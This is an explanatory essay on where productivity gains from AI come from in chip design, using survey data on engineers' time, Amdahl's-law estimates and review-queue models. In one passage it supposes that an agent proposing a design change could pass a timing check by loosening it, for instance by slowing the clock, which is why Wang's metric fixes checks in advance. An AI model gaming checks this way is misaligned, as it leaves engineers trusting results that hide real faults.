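# Does AI-assisted code generation matter less than everything around it? Where productivity gains come from in chip design

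## How is a chip designed, and which of the work is writing new code?

A digital chip is a circuit, often of billions of transistors, that stores bits and computes with them in step with a clock. Engineers describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog rather than placing the transistors by hand. They write this description at the register-transfer level (RTL), which means it specifies what the circuit does on each clock cycle. Specialised programs called electronic design automation (EDA) tools then simulate the description, turn it into logic gates, lay the gates out and check the result.

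Language models can now write RTL code, but engineers disagree about how much that helps. Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design arm, argues in *Bringing agentic AI to silicon development* that generating Verilog matters much less than supporting the other development work. Whether that is right depends partly on what the other work involves.

According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. A tiny block of such a chip goes through the same stages as the whole and is easier to follow. One example is a queue between a part of the chip that sends data in bursts and a part that reads it steadily. The queue holds each item until the receiver is ready and passes items on in the order they arrived.

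### From a specification to tested code

An architect or senior designer starts with a written specification. For the queue, it fixes the number of slots, the behaviour on reset, and what happens when the sender writes into a full queue or the receiver reads from an empty one. Plain words can leave requirements ambiguous. Wang (2026) points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that "preserve throughput" can mean one transfer per clock cycle in steady operation, a limit on the average rate under bursty traffic, or a guarantee about delay when the receiver stalls. Feedback at this stage comes mostly from other people. At OpenTitan, an open-source chip project, authors share a proposed specification with the whole community before a technical committee votes on it. *Week 12* (2024), a post on Harvard Edge's course blog, allows weeks for this phase when the chip is a new processor.

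A design engineer then writes the RTL code. YosysHQ's *Getting started*, a tutorial for an open-source verification tool, includes a queue with 16 one-byte slots, and its core takes about twenty lines. A counter holds an address from 0 to 15. It goes up by one on each clock tick when its enable signal is high and returns to 0 after 15, so the slots form a ring. The design uses two of these counters, one for the next slot to write and one for the next slot to read. A few more lines handle a full or empty queue. A light open-source compiler can check the code for basic errors in seconds, but according to Annapurna Labs, even basic checks can take minutes to hours with commercial tools.

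Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing. Verification means checking before manufacture that a design does what its specification describes, and separate verification engineers usually do it. For simulation they write a testbench, which is code that feeds inputs to the simulated design and checks its outputs. The queue's testbench would write and read at random moments and compare what comes out with its own list of what went in, which serves as a simple reference model. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) also lists test scenarios, checkers and coverage models among the things these engineers write. Coverage measures how much of a design's code or intended behaviour the tests have exercised, such as whether any test filled all 16 slots. After each change the team reruns a large set of tests, called a regression, to catch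 new failures, often overnight. OpenTitan's *Available Data* describes a public dashboard that shows each night's tests for every block, the fraction that passed and the share of the design code that they executed.

Simulation covers only the inputs that somebody tried, while formal verification proves mathematically that a design satisfies stated properties under stated assumptions. The engineer writes the properties as assertions, which are statements of what the design must always or never do. One assertion in the YosysHQ queue requires the number of stored items to match the distance between the write address and the read address. When the reader follows the tutorial and switches off the lines that handle full and empty queues, the tool finds a counterexample within two seconds. In it, a read in the first clock cycle, before anything has been stored, moves the read address ahead of the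 write address. Raising the capacity from 16 slots to 17 breaks the same assertion, because a four-bit address can number only 16 slots.

A passing result also needs careful interpretation, because the tool's bounded check covers only 20 clock cycles by default. At most one item can enter a queue per cycle, so a queue with 100 slots never fills up in that time, and the check would miss a fault that appears only when the queue is full. A proof without such a bound covers that case, but as Wang stresses, it cannot show that the property captures what the specification's author meant.

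### From code to layout

In logic synthesis, a tool translates the RTL code into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. Physical-design engineers then turn the netlist into a layout. *AutoEDA* (2025) gives the usual order of steps. Floorplanning arranges the large blocks, placement gives each gate an exact position, clock-tree synthesis builds the network that distributes the clock, and routing adds the metal wires. The tools handle the geometry, while the engineers write the scripts that drive the tools and the constraints that set the target clock speed. The engineers also spend a good deal of time on the reports the tools produce.

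Engineers wait much longer for those reports when the design is large. In *MCP4EDA* (2025), one pass through synthesis and layout took about a minute for designs of roughly 5,000 square micrometres and about three minutes for designs ten times as large. Aich, Sakariya and Joshi, at Texas Instruments, report that a single place-and-route pass on a large design takes one to two weeks, even after it is split into parts. Engineers repeat these steps many times, and according to *VeriLoC* (2025), going through the full set of tools takes months, even for large teams.

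Timing causes many of the repeats. A signal has to get from one storage element to the next within a clock cycle, but designers don't know exactly how long the wires will be until layout. *TimingLLM* (Ashrafi, 2026) describes designers waiting hours for a full synthesis and layout run to find out that a module is too slow. Changing the design until every signal arrives in time is called timing closure.

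Wang works through a hypothetical timing repair on a buffer much like the queue. The receiver's "ready" signal has to travel through the buffer to the sender, and the path is too long. An obvious repair is to store the signal for one cycle, but then the sender sees it a cycle late. The sender can send another item just after the receiver has stopped accepting, and if the buffer has no spare slot, that item is lost. A test in which the receiver never stalls won't catch the bug. So a change of a few lines, made because of wire delay, sends the block back through simulation, formal verification, synthesis and layout. Krishna and colleagues call such a last-minute RTL change the most expensive and painful part of the human design process.

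Once timing holds, the team runs its final checks, known as sign-off. Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues (2026) list four in *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education*: whether the layout obeys the factory's design rules, whether it contains the same circuit as the schematic, whether the timing holds, and whether different versions of the design are logically equivalent. They also found that a chip with many contributors needs one experienced person to look after the top-level design, track what has passed verification and enforce the deadline for design changes. That person may write very little code. After sign-off, the team sends the layout to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out.

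### Manufacture and the price of a late fault

Chips spend about 12 weeks in the factory on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to a 2021 industry figure that Wang quotes. Assembly and final test can add four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components. When the chips come back, validation engineers begin bring-up, the first operation on real hardware. They check power, clock and reset, then connect through a debug port and run software on each part. For the queue, they might run a small program that pushes a burst of data through and checks what comes out.

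Formal verification found the empty-queue fault in two seconds, and the repair was to put a few lines back. If the fault had reached the finished chip, an engineer might have seen only that some data occasionally arrived wrong. Hu and Ash (2026), in *Chat Debugging*, explain that engineers have limited means to observe the inside of a fabricated chip, repeat a failure or control the conditions that produce it. Once they find the cause, correcting it may require a respin, a further round of manufacture. Hu and Ash estimate that a respin takes up to two months and costs upwards of $5 million to $7 million, depending on the process and on how many layers of the chip have to change. Two months looks optimistic compared with the factory times above.

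Manufacturing a chip costs more on the most advanced processes. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, the verification specialist Harry Foster writes that a set of masks, the patterns used to print the chip's layers, costs tens of millions of dollars at 3 nanometres, and that one respin can wipe out a product cycle. Respins are common. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents designing a chip for manufacture, on any process, reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version could go into production. Older processes cost far less. Pezzarossa and colleagues report that the Technical University of Denmark paid about €15,000 for a fabrication slot at 130 nanometres.

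All of this concerns an ASIC, a chip manufactured for one purpose. An FPGA is a chip whose logic engineers can reprogram after manufacture. The queue's RTL code and tests could be much the same on either. The FPGA's tools also place and route the design, but onto logic that already exists on the device. Fixing a late fault therefore requires another run of the tools and a new round of tests, but no return to the factory. This is cheaper, but it can still be expensive. Sigasi, a vendor of hardware-design software, notes that in aerospace and other regulated markets a correction can trigger revalidation and new paperwork. It also quotes a 2024 survey in which at least one non-trivial bug reached production in 87% of FPGA projects.

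### Which of this is new design code?

The table sorts the work on the queue into three groups. "Design code" here means RTL code that becomes part of the chip.

| Stage | New design code | Other code | Reading, judging and coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | None | Sometimes an executable model | Settling what a full queue should do; review |
| RTL design | The queue itself | Build scripts | Reading the specification; code review |
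| Simulation and formal verification | None | Testbench, reference model, assertions, coverage models | Working out why a test failed; deciding when to stop testing |
| Synthesis and layout | None | Tool scripts, timing constraints | Reading timing reports; choosing a repair |
| Sign-off and tape-out | None | Scripts for the final checks | Resolving violations; freezing the design |
| Bring-up | None | Test programs for the real chip | Tracing faults; deciding on a respin |

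The column for new design code is nearly empty, but the table counts stages, not hours. A block with complicated arithmetic would also need far more RTL code than a queue. Later stages also require edits to the RTL code. Those edits are part of debug, the work of finding and fixing the cause of a failure, and finding the cause often takes longer than changing the code.

Much of the last column depends on knowledge that is hard to find. According to Annapurna Labs, an engineer who wants to know why a testbench fails may have to search specifications, code repositories, regression logs and old tickets. Some of what the engineer needs was never written down. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists, as examples of such unwritten knowledge, teams' habits for finishing verification and for patching designs late in a project.

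How much code generation appears to matter depends on whether the testbenches, assertions and scripts in the "other code" column are counted with design code or with the surrounding work. A language model that writes a testbench is plainly generating code, and counting this work with design code makes code generation a large part of chip engineering. If it is counted with the surrounding work, the same gain from the same tool becomes evidence that code generation matters less. For example, Annapurna Labs' article plays down writing Verilog from scratch, but the first gain it reports is in generating testbenches.

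Here, "surrounding work" means all engineering work on a chip other than writing new design code, including writing testbenches, assertions, tool scripts and reference models. This definition fits the research, where "code generation" has mostly meant generating RTL. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) classifies 46 published systems, and the largest share generate RTL code. Other definitions are possible, and this one favours the surrounding work because it counts code such as testbenches as part of it.

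### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and code and generates text in response to a request. On its own, it can draw only on its training and what the user supplies. Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search for documents relevant to the question, such as the queue's specification and last night's failure log, which the model uses to answer. An agent is a language model that runs tools and uses the results to choose its next step. For example, it might write the queue, run the simulator and revise the code in response to an error message. Krishna and colleagues report that an agent took a small processor from a 219-word requirements document to a finished layout in 12 hours.

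Youngman and colleagues argue that language models suit the early stages of chip design better than the late ones, because specifications, RTL code and constraints are all text. Layout is geometry, and language models have mostly been used there to write tool scripts and interpret reports. Feedback also takes longer in the later stages. Tschand and colleagues describe a "feedback loop crisis" across computing, in which models generate candidates quickly but checking them is slow, and gets slower closer to the silicon.

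### What "more productive" can mean

A claim that AI makes chip engineers more productive may refer to any of four quantities, and they can move in different directions.

Time per task is the easiest to measure. Suppose an engineer used to need two hours to write the queue and now needs ten minutes. Engineering hours per project also include the time colleagues spend reviewing the generated code and tracing faults in it, so the project may save much less than an hour and fifty minutes, or even take longer.

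Calendar time is the time from start to delivery. Finishing the queue at noon instead of two o'clock doesn't shorten it if the queue has to wait for that night's regression anyway. Conversely, a company that buys more computers for its simulations can deliver sooner without reducing anyone's work.

The quality of the result also matters, including the faults that remain and the chip's speed, area and power consumption. Because a respin is expensive, a method that saves weeks of coding but lets one more serious fault reach the factory may well cost more than it saves.

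To tie speed to quality, Wang proposes measuring the time until an accepted change, which is a design change that has passed all its required checks. The team fixes those checks in advance, and the agent proposing a change cannot loosen them. Otherwise, it could pass a timing check by slowing down the clock. The measure still can't fairly compare teams that require different levels of assurance, and Wang wants it reported alongside human effort, computing costs and the defects that independent tests find afterwards.

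## Where do chip engineers spend their time?

An AI tool can save a lot of time only on work that takes a lot of time. The best-known figures on how chip engineers divide their hours come from a survey run by Wilson Research Group, a market-research firm, roughly every two years since 2007. Siemens EDA, which sells simulators and other verification tools, pays for it. According to Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2022), Siemens writes the questions and analyses the answers, but keeps its own customer list out of the sample to limit bias. The final 2022 sample was 980 people, most of them design or verification engineers, according to Siemens.

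The survey relies on people's estimates of their own time rather than on timesheets. The stated margin of error of 3.7 percentage points covers only sampling error. It doesn't cover errors of memory, and people may remember unpleasant weeks of debugging better than pleasant weeks of design. Siemens also has a commercial interest in verification looking like a big problem. Leaving out its customers reduces bias in who was surveyed, but not in what they were asked.

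### Designers and verification engineers

In *Part 8*, a 2022 Siemens blog post, study author Harry Foster reports that ASIC designers spent 51% of their time on design and 49% on verification, or checking that designs work. Given the margin of error, that is an even split. The split has also been stable. *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) put the design share at 47% in 2014, 53% in 2016, 54% in 2018 and 53% in 2020. For the designer of the small queue described earlier, verification might mean running a few simulations before handing the code over, and later helping a verification engineer work out why a test failed.

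Verification engineers used to be the smaller group. On the average ASIC project in 2007, according to Foster's slides, the number of designers peaked at 7.8 and the number of verification engineers at 4.8. By 2020 the figures were 10.3 and 11.4. In 2022 there was about one verification engineer per designer, and Zheng and colleagues give the 2024 peaks as over 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers. (SemiWiki, a website that covers the chip industry, reports growth of 50% in designers and 144% in verification engineers between 2014 and 2022. Those percentages fit the period since 2007, not since 2014.)

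The ratio of verification engineers to designers hardly depends on the size of the chip. In 2020, designs with under a million logic gates averaged 5.1 designers and 4.7 verification engineers, and designs with over 80 million averaged 16.3 and 17.6. The ratio depends much more on the kind of chip. Siemens says five verification engineers per designer is not unusual for processors.

The survey also asks verification engineers how they divide their time. The table gives their answers for 2020 and 2022.

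| Task | ASIC, 2020 | ASIC, 2022 | FPGA, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | 41% | 47% | 47% |
| Writing tests and running simulations | 24% | 21% | 19% |
| Building testbenches | 19% | 15% | 17% |
| Planning tests | 13% | 13% | 11% |
| Other | 3% | 5% | 6% |

The 2022 ASIC column corrects an apparent mistake in its source. A SemiWiki article on that year's survey lists test planning at 47% and debug at 13%, but the labels were almost certainly swapped. Foster's blog post says that verification engineers spent more time on debug than on anything else, and SemiWiki's report of a talk by Foster puts debug at 47%. Test planning was also at 13% in 2020. The smaller figures in the column come from the same article, so they are a little less reliable, although each is within four points of its 2020 value. The FPGA column comes from a separate SemiWiki article with the labels in the expected order.

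The debug share seems to have held steady since then. Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule* (2025) cites 47% from the 2024 survey for both ASIC and FPGA engineers. Siemens' summary of the 2026 results has no newer split by task; the detailed charts are in a separate collection, the *2026 Functional Verification Data Atlas*.

Debug is also hard to plan for. Foster points out that debug time varies so much between projects that a manager learns little about the next project from the last one. An average of 47% may therefore cover both a team that finished debugging quickly and one that spent months on a few difficult failures.

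### How much of the time is design?

Designers and verification engineers spend nearly the same amount of time on design and debug, respectively. Designers reported spending 51% of their time on design, and verification engineers reported spending 47% of theirs on debug. The two groups were about equal in size in 2022, so these shares come to about 25.5% and 23.5% of their combined time.

The true share of debug is probably higher, because designers' 49 hours of verification must include some debugging. The survey figures don't show how designers divide those hours, but if they split them the way verification engineers do, debug would take about 35% of the combined time.

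The balance depends on who is on the team. The next table shows the same calculation for other teams, using time splits from the nearest available survey.

| Team | Design, by designers | Debug, by verification engineers |
|---|---|---|
| ASIC, 2022: equal numbers | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| ASIC, 2024: 12 designers, 14 verification engineers | 23% | 25% |
| FPGA, 2020: 4.5 designers, 4 verification engineers | 28% | 22% |
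| Processor: 1 designer per 5 verification engineers | 8.5% | 39% |

The processor row is the least reliable because it is based on the assumption that engineers on processor projects divide their time the way other engineers do. The FPGA row hides wide variation between projects. SemiWiki reports that 22% of FPGA projects in 2022 had no verification engineers, so the designers did all the checking. Every row also uses peak headcount as a stand-in for hours. If the verification team peaks late and shrinks quickly while the designers stay throughout, the table understates the share of time spent on design.

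Even 25.5% overstates the time spent writing design code, because the survey puts all design work in a single category. A designer might spend a morning reading the specification, sketching two ways to handle a full queue and reviewing a colleague's code. That is all design work, but it produces no new code. The survey doesn't measure how much design time goes into writing code, but if it were half, writing new design code would take about 13% of the combined hours.

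The calculation also leaves out everyone who is neither a designer nor a verification engineer, including physical-design engineers, firmware engineers and managers. If these people made up a quarter of a project's staff, design would fall from 25.5% of the combined time to about 19% of the whole project's time.

Counting test code as code generation raises the share again. In 2022, verification engineers spent 15% of their time building testbenches and 21% writing tests and running simulations, or 36 of every 100 hours. Adding the designer's 51 hours gives 87 out of 200, or 43.5%. This is an upper limit for the listed tasks, because some of those hours go into waiting for simulations or thinking about the design, though designers also write some test code.

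The hours spent on each task are also an imperfect measure of its importance because bugs in the design code cause part of the debug work. In the talk that SemiWiki reports, Foster argued that creating fewer bugs is as important for cutting debug time as better debug tools. The article adds an industry rule of thumb that new code contains 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, whatever the language. If an engineer can replace 1,000 lines of RTL code with 100 lines in a higher-level language, the expected number of bugs falls to between 2 and 5. Similarly, a language model that writes code with fewer bugs than a human designer would save time in debug as well as in design, while one that writes code with more bugs would add debug time.

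Foster writes that projects that spend very little of their time on verification typically reuse a lot of already verified blocks, while those that spend the most often have a high proportion of newly developed ones. So new design code takes time to write and then a lot more time to check.

### NVIDIA's estimate

*ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) describes language models that NVIDIA trained for its own chip engineers. It cites internal NVIDIA studies which found that debug and checklist tasks take up to 60% of a typical chip designer's time. The tasks concern specifications, testbench construction, architecture, and tools or infrastructure. The experts on these subjects may be on the other side of the world, so designers can also lose time waiting for answers.

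This is higher than the survey's 49%, but the two figures can't be compared directly because they cover different categories of work. Checking an architecture document against a list would probably count as design in the Siemens survey and as a checklist task at NVIDIA. For the same reason, the figures can't be added together. A designer who spends 60% of the week on checklist tasks has 40% left for everything else, including thinking through and writing new design code.

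The estimate is useful because it comes from a company that designs some of the world's most complicated chips and doesn't sell verification tools. But the evidence for it is thin, since "up to" could describe a typical team or the worst one, and the paper doesn't include the internal studies' method or the number of engineers they covered. Liu and colleagues also cite the figure as a reason to build a chatbot that answers engineers' questions, so they had some incentive to prefer a big number. Together, the estimate and the survey make it hard to believe that designers spend most of their time writing code, but they don't show whether the surrounding work takes 50% of their time or 70%.

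### Half of project time, or 70% of effort?

People in the industry often say that verification takes 70% of a chip project. SemiWiki puts it at about 70% of total time, "pretty constant since 2008". Zheng and colleagues cite estimates of 60–70% of development cost and schedule. Foster wrote in a 2025 post for Siemens that 60–70% of engineering effort "belongs in verification", which is partly advice about how much effort companies should spend.

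Foster's survey averages are lower. ASIC projects spent 57% of project time on verification in 2014, 54% in 2016, 53% in 2018 and 56% in 2020. For FPGA projects, the average rose from 46% to 51% over the same period. In the executive findings of Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), verification takes roughly half of project time. Individual projects vary widely around these averages, with some below 20% and others above 80%.

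Much of the disagreement may come from people measuring verification as a share of different totals. In the 200 hours above, the designer spends 49 on verification and the verification engineer spends all 100, which makes 74.5% of their combined time. Adding physical designers, firmware engineers and managers to the total lowers that share, possibly to not much more than half. A respondent who reads "project time" as calendar time is measuring something else, because design and verification overlap for much of a project. After the 2012 survey, Foster wrote in Siemens' *Part 6* that he didn't believe there was a simple answer to how much effort a project spends on verification, and that one has to look at several measures together.

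For judging how much labour an AI tool could save, the share of working hours is the better guide.

### A new way of finding participants

Comparing the surveys over time became harder in 2024, when the recruitment method changed. According to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), participants from 2007 to 2022 came from industry lists, including the members of Verification Academy, Siemens' own training site. Its members probably do more verification than the average chip engineer, which may have pushed the early figures up. Since 2024, a commercial sample provider has supplied the participants, who must show relevant experience, and more people responsible for whole systems seem to have taken part. Siemens therefore warns against comparing exact values from before and after the change, although it kept the wording of recurring questions the same.

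Siemens' documents give conflicting dates for this. The *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a random sample of 597 people from several industry lists, much like the 2022 method. If the later account is right, the 2024 report misdescribed its sample. Some questions in 2024 also went unanswered unusually often. Responses were much more complete in 2026, when most questions went unanswered by 0% to 5% of participants and the worst one by about 10%.

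The figures on time still look fairly reliable. Designers reported spending 49% of their time on verification in 2022 and about 50% in 2024, and verification engineers reported spending 47% of theirs on debugging in both years. If the 2026 account of the recruitment is correct, the 2022 and 2024 groups were chosen differently but gave almost the same answers. Siemens's recruitment method therefore probably didn't produce the result, though both groups could have misremembered in similar ways.

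### Late projects and respins

Most chip projects finish late, and this was already true in 2012. Foster's slides put the share of ASIC projects behind schedule at 67% in 2012, 69% in 2016 and 68% in 2020, and SemiWiki gives 66% for 2022. The share rose to 75% in 2024, according to Foster in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Most projects were also late in 2026.

First-silicon success has changed far more, falling from a historical rate of about 30% of ASIC projects to 24% in 2022. Siemens gives 14.4% for 2024 and 5% for 2026.

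The drop from 24% to 14.4% coincides with the new recruitment method, so part of it may come from asking different people. The drop from 14.4% to 5% doesn't have that problem. The 2026 survey had 604 participants, 320 on ASIC projects and 284 on FPGA projects, and 5% of the ASIC group is about 16 people. The margin of error for that group is about 2.4 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of more than nine points.

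The mix of projects could still explain some of it. Siemens reports particularly strong participation in 2026 from teams working on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Foster has also pointed to carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own without decades of experience. Matt Graham of Cadence, another maker of design tools, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without a matching increase in staff.

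Some respins are expected. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a third toolmaker, said in the same article that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. A company that budgets for a second version and gets what it wanted from it may have met all its own goals, even though it fails the survey's test of first-silicon success.

Foster writes that the data don't support any simple explanation for the fall, whether a shortage of verification engineers, poor methods, schedule pressure, larger designs or too little automation. The case against code generation would be easier to make if too little verification were the only cause. He also says the study doesn't establish that any individual change, such as more processors or AI accelerators on the chip, lowers the success rate. His preferred explanation is that chips have become systems in which hardware, software, power and security interact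 in ways that no single team checks. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how these interactions can make the finished product fail even when a block is correct, with its coverage targets met and its formal properties proved. This explanation is plausible, but it is also an interpretation of trends that happened at the same time, and it comes from a company whose products are meant to help with the problem.

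The causes of respins in the earlier surveys suggest that better RTL verification alone could prevent only some of them. In 2022, according to SemiWiki's report of Foster's talk, logic and functional flaws accounted for about half of the failures. Other common causes included analog circuits, power consumption and clocking. Some of the functional flaws came from specifications that were wrong or that changed during the project, rather than from designers' mistakes. A chip with a wrong specification can still need a respin even if a designer or a language model writes code that implements the specification perfectly.

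It would be just as hasty to blame the extra respins on AI, even though 82.8% of the 2026 participants in Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reported using it in verification beyond pilot projects.

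## How much can faster coding shorten a chip project?

Even if a language model could write all of a chip's design code instantly, engineers would still have to do the rest of the project. Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967, and Amdahl's law applies to any job in which only part of the work gets faster.

Let the whole job take 1 unit of time. A share p of it gets faster by a factor s, so that part now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

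speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). A tool that helps only with the share p of the work can't exceed this limit, however fast it is.

### The value of free code

On the average ASIC team in 2022, design took 25.5% of designers' and verification engineers' combined time. If we again assume that writing code took half of that, it took 12.75% of the total. If writing code took no time, output per hour would be 1/(1 − 0.1275), or 1.15, times as high. Doubling coding speed would make it 1.07 times as high, and coding ten times faster would make it 1.13 times as high. If all design work took no time, including the thinking and reviewing, output per hour would be 1.34 times as high.

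Verification engineers spent another 23.5% of the combined time debugging. A tool that halved this time would give an overall speedup of 1.13 times, about the same as coding ten times faster.

The assumption that half of design time is coding is a plausible guess. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, cite a 2019 study of 5,928 software developers at Microsoft, who spent 15% of their time coding. Bug fixing, testing, code review and documentation brought the total to 44%, and Lee and colleagues calculate that doing all of this ten times faster would speed up the developers' work overall by a factor of 1.66. They say no comparable data exist for chip design, though the Siemens survey fills part of that gap.

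The next table shows how the results change with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Coding takes no time | Verification engineers' debug takes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| ASIC team, 2022; coding is half of design | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Same team; coding is a quarter of design | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| Same team; coding is three quarters of design | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| Same team, plus other staff who make up a quarter of the project | 1.11 | 1.10 |
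| FPGA team, 2020; coding is half of design | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Processor team with five verification engineers per designer; coding is half of design | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| Verification takes half of project time and design the other half; coding is half of design | 1.33 | 1.13 |

The last row deliberately favors coding by using the 2026 figure from Siemens and treating everything except verification as design, as if nobody worked on layout or management. Even then, eliminating coding time makes the team only a third more productive. The comparison between the two columns is also uneven, since halving the time for a task is a much more modest goal than eliminating it.

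Including test code affects the speedup limit more than any of these assumptions. If a model also wrote all the tests and testbenches, it could take over as much as 43.5% of the work, and the limit would rise to 1.77.

### The cost of checking

Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but generated code may need more checking. If writing code took no time, a project would save 12.75 of every 100 hours. The 74.5 hours outside design all go into verification, and increasing them by about 17% would cancel that saving. A 10% increase would leave a speed-up of 1.06.

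Some evidence from software points each way. One engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing an AI-assisted implementation takes three to four times as long as generating it. That could just be because generation is very quick, and the ratio doesn't show whether the review takes longer than reviewing a colleague's code. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), more engineers thought their testing time had fallen than thought it had risen, which surprised the researchers. Less testing could mean that the code was better or that people had become less careful.

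Lee and colleagues report many cases in which AI generated both a chip design and its tests, although good practice keeps the two separate. If the AI-generated design handles a full queue incorrectly, the test can contain the same error, and the design will pass. Someone therefore has to check the tests against the specification, which uses up part of the time saved.

People may also wait longer for a decision even when the average decision takes less work, as *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows with a queueing model. Suppose a senior engineer receives a design change every two hours on average, at random times, and takes exactly an hour to deal with each. In this model, a change waits half an hour on average before the engineer starts on it. Now suppose AI cuts the job to an 18-minute review, but one change in 20 hides a fault that takes the engineer another ten hours to fix.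 The average work per change falls from 60 minutes to 48, but the average wait rises to about two and a quarter hours, because every change that arrives during a long repair has to wait for it to end.

The model also predicts that busy reviewers will check fewer drafts and spend less time on each, because every minute of review delays other work. This is reasonable for the reviewer, but it lets more faults through when the team has the least time to repair them. However fast AI writes the first draft, it can relieve an overloaded reviewer only if the review and expected repairs take less of the reviewer's time than doing the job by hand.

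### Hours saved and weeks saved

The calculation so far covers labour, but the finish date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must happen one after another.

Suppose a designer needs four weeks to write a block while a verification engineer spends six weeks building its testbench. Testing and debugging then take eight weeks, so the block is ready after 14. If a model writes the design code in an afternoon, the designer gains nearly four weeks for other work, but the block still takes 14 weeks because testing can't start until the testbench is finished. If a model instead halves the time needed to build the testbench, the block is ready after 12 weeks. This saves two weeks rather than three because testing now has to wait for the design code, which still takes four weeks. Only then would faster coding make the block ready sooner.

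Faster coding can also matter more than coding's share of working hours suggests when it is on the critical path. Late in a project, a dozen engineers may be waiting for one designer to correct a fault. If a model saves that designer a day, it saves the project a day and may also spare the other engineers idle time. Measuring how often this happens requires records of which tasks were waiting for others, which a survey of working hours doesn't provide.

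### Three clocks

*Between Spark and Silicon*, published by Wang in November 2026, builds a broader argument on the same idea. It separates three clocks in a hardware project: the time to produce a candidate design, the time to establish that it is acceptable, and the time to commit it to hardware and see the result. For a small change to the queue, these might take minutes, days and months respectively. The clocks overlap, but speeding up the first doesn't speed up the other two. Wang therefore wants to measure the time until a change is accepted. Changes that never pass their checks have to stay in the statistics as failures, since otherwise a tool could look fast by succeeding only on easy changes.

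Generating candidates faster can even lengthen the wait for test results. Suppose a company's licences allow ten simulations at once and each takes eight hours, so it can run 30 a day. If an agent produces 100 candidates a day, the backlog will keep growing unless a faster filter, such as a quick check for basic errors, rejects more than 70 of them first. In general, Wang says, the number of candidates admitted per day multiplied by the work each one needs must stay below what the simulators or reviewers can do in a day. The filter can help select candidates for full testing, but it can't replace the final check.

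Lee and colleagues see a similar risk in practice. Companies usually pay for EDA tools per seat per year and share a limited pool of licences, so engineers have learnt to run the slow tools sparingly. An agent can start and monitor these runs without supervision, but its mistakes add failed runs. Zalcberg notes in *AI tools* that an agent writing software can often check within seconds whether its code works, while one working on a chip may wait overnight for a simulation or half a day for synthesis before it can try again.

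Wang's remedy is to avoid repeating checks that a change can't have affected. Let V be the cost of running all the checks on a design, Λ the share of that cost that a change makes it necessary to spend again, and O the cost of keeping track of which results still hold. Reusing the old results pays when

O < (1 − Λ)V

The bookkeeping has to take less time than the checks it avoids. In Wang's example, a change initially takes 100 units of time: 20 to write the candidate, 10 for coordination and review, and 70 for checks. Writing the candidate 20 times faster cuts the total to 81. If the change also affects only a quarter of the checks and the bookkeeping takes 4 units, the total falls to 32.5, about a third of the original time. But if the change affects every check, the total is 85, which is 4 more than without the bookkeeping.

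The units are invented, and the argument depends on how many existing results a real change affects. A new rule for handling a full queue probably leaves a proof about an unrelated decoder valid, but it could shift gate placement across the chip and make every timing report out of date. The team also has to work out in advance which results depend on which parts of the design, and doing so may save effort overall only after many changes.

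Manufacturing makes the third clock hard to speed up. In one of Wang's scenarios for an ASIC over the next three to five years, specification and coding become four times faster, verification becomes twice as fast and the later stages improve a little, so the project takes 32% less time. Verification saves more time than specification and coding, despite its smaller speed-up, because Wang assumes it takes up 35% of the original schedule and they take up 15%. These inputs are also hypothetical.

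Respins can matter more than all of this. If a respin would delay a chip by 20 weeks, an extra verification step that takes two weeks shortens the expected schedule when it cuts the chance of a respin by more than ten percentage points. A coding tool that saves two weeks lengthens the expected schedule if it raises that chance by more than ten points.

Wang measured no real projects, so the essay is best read as a careful proposal for what to measure. Wang also says what would count against its argument, which is a faster code generator shortening the time to an accepted change almost in proportion, without adding work downstream or loosening the checks.

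### Better code instead of faster code

A serious weakness of the argument from time shares is that it treats coding and debugging as separate tasks, even though bad code causes debugging. According to SemiWiki, Foster argued for fewer bugs by borrowing quality-management pioneer W. Edwards Deming's principle that inspection can't put quality into a product. Foster wants engineers to run static and formal checks on new code before they add it to the shared design, so that the overnight regression confirms what they already know instead of finding bugs. An agent could run those checks every time it writes code.

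The gain could be large, but it depends on how many bugs the generated code has. Suppose that code takes no time to write and that verification engineers' debug time is proportional to the number of bugs. If the generated code has half as many bugs as a designer's, the project saves 12.75 hours of coding and 11.75 of debugging, a speed-up of 1.32. If it has twice as many, the project takes longer than before, and the speed-up falls to 0.90. Going from twice as many bugs to half as many therefore changes the speed-up much more than writing the code instantly, which only raises it from 1 to 1.15.

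This probably overstates the effect, because engineers also debug testbenches, scripts and specifications, and one obscure bug can take longer to find than 20 simple ones. But the direction of the effect is clear enough, so the case against code generation is weaker than it looks from the 12.75% figure.

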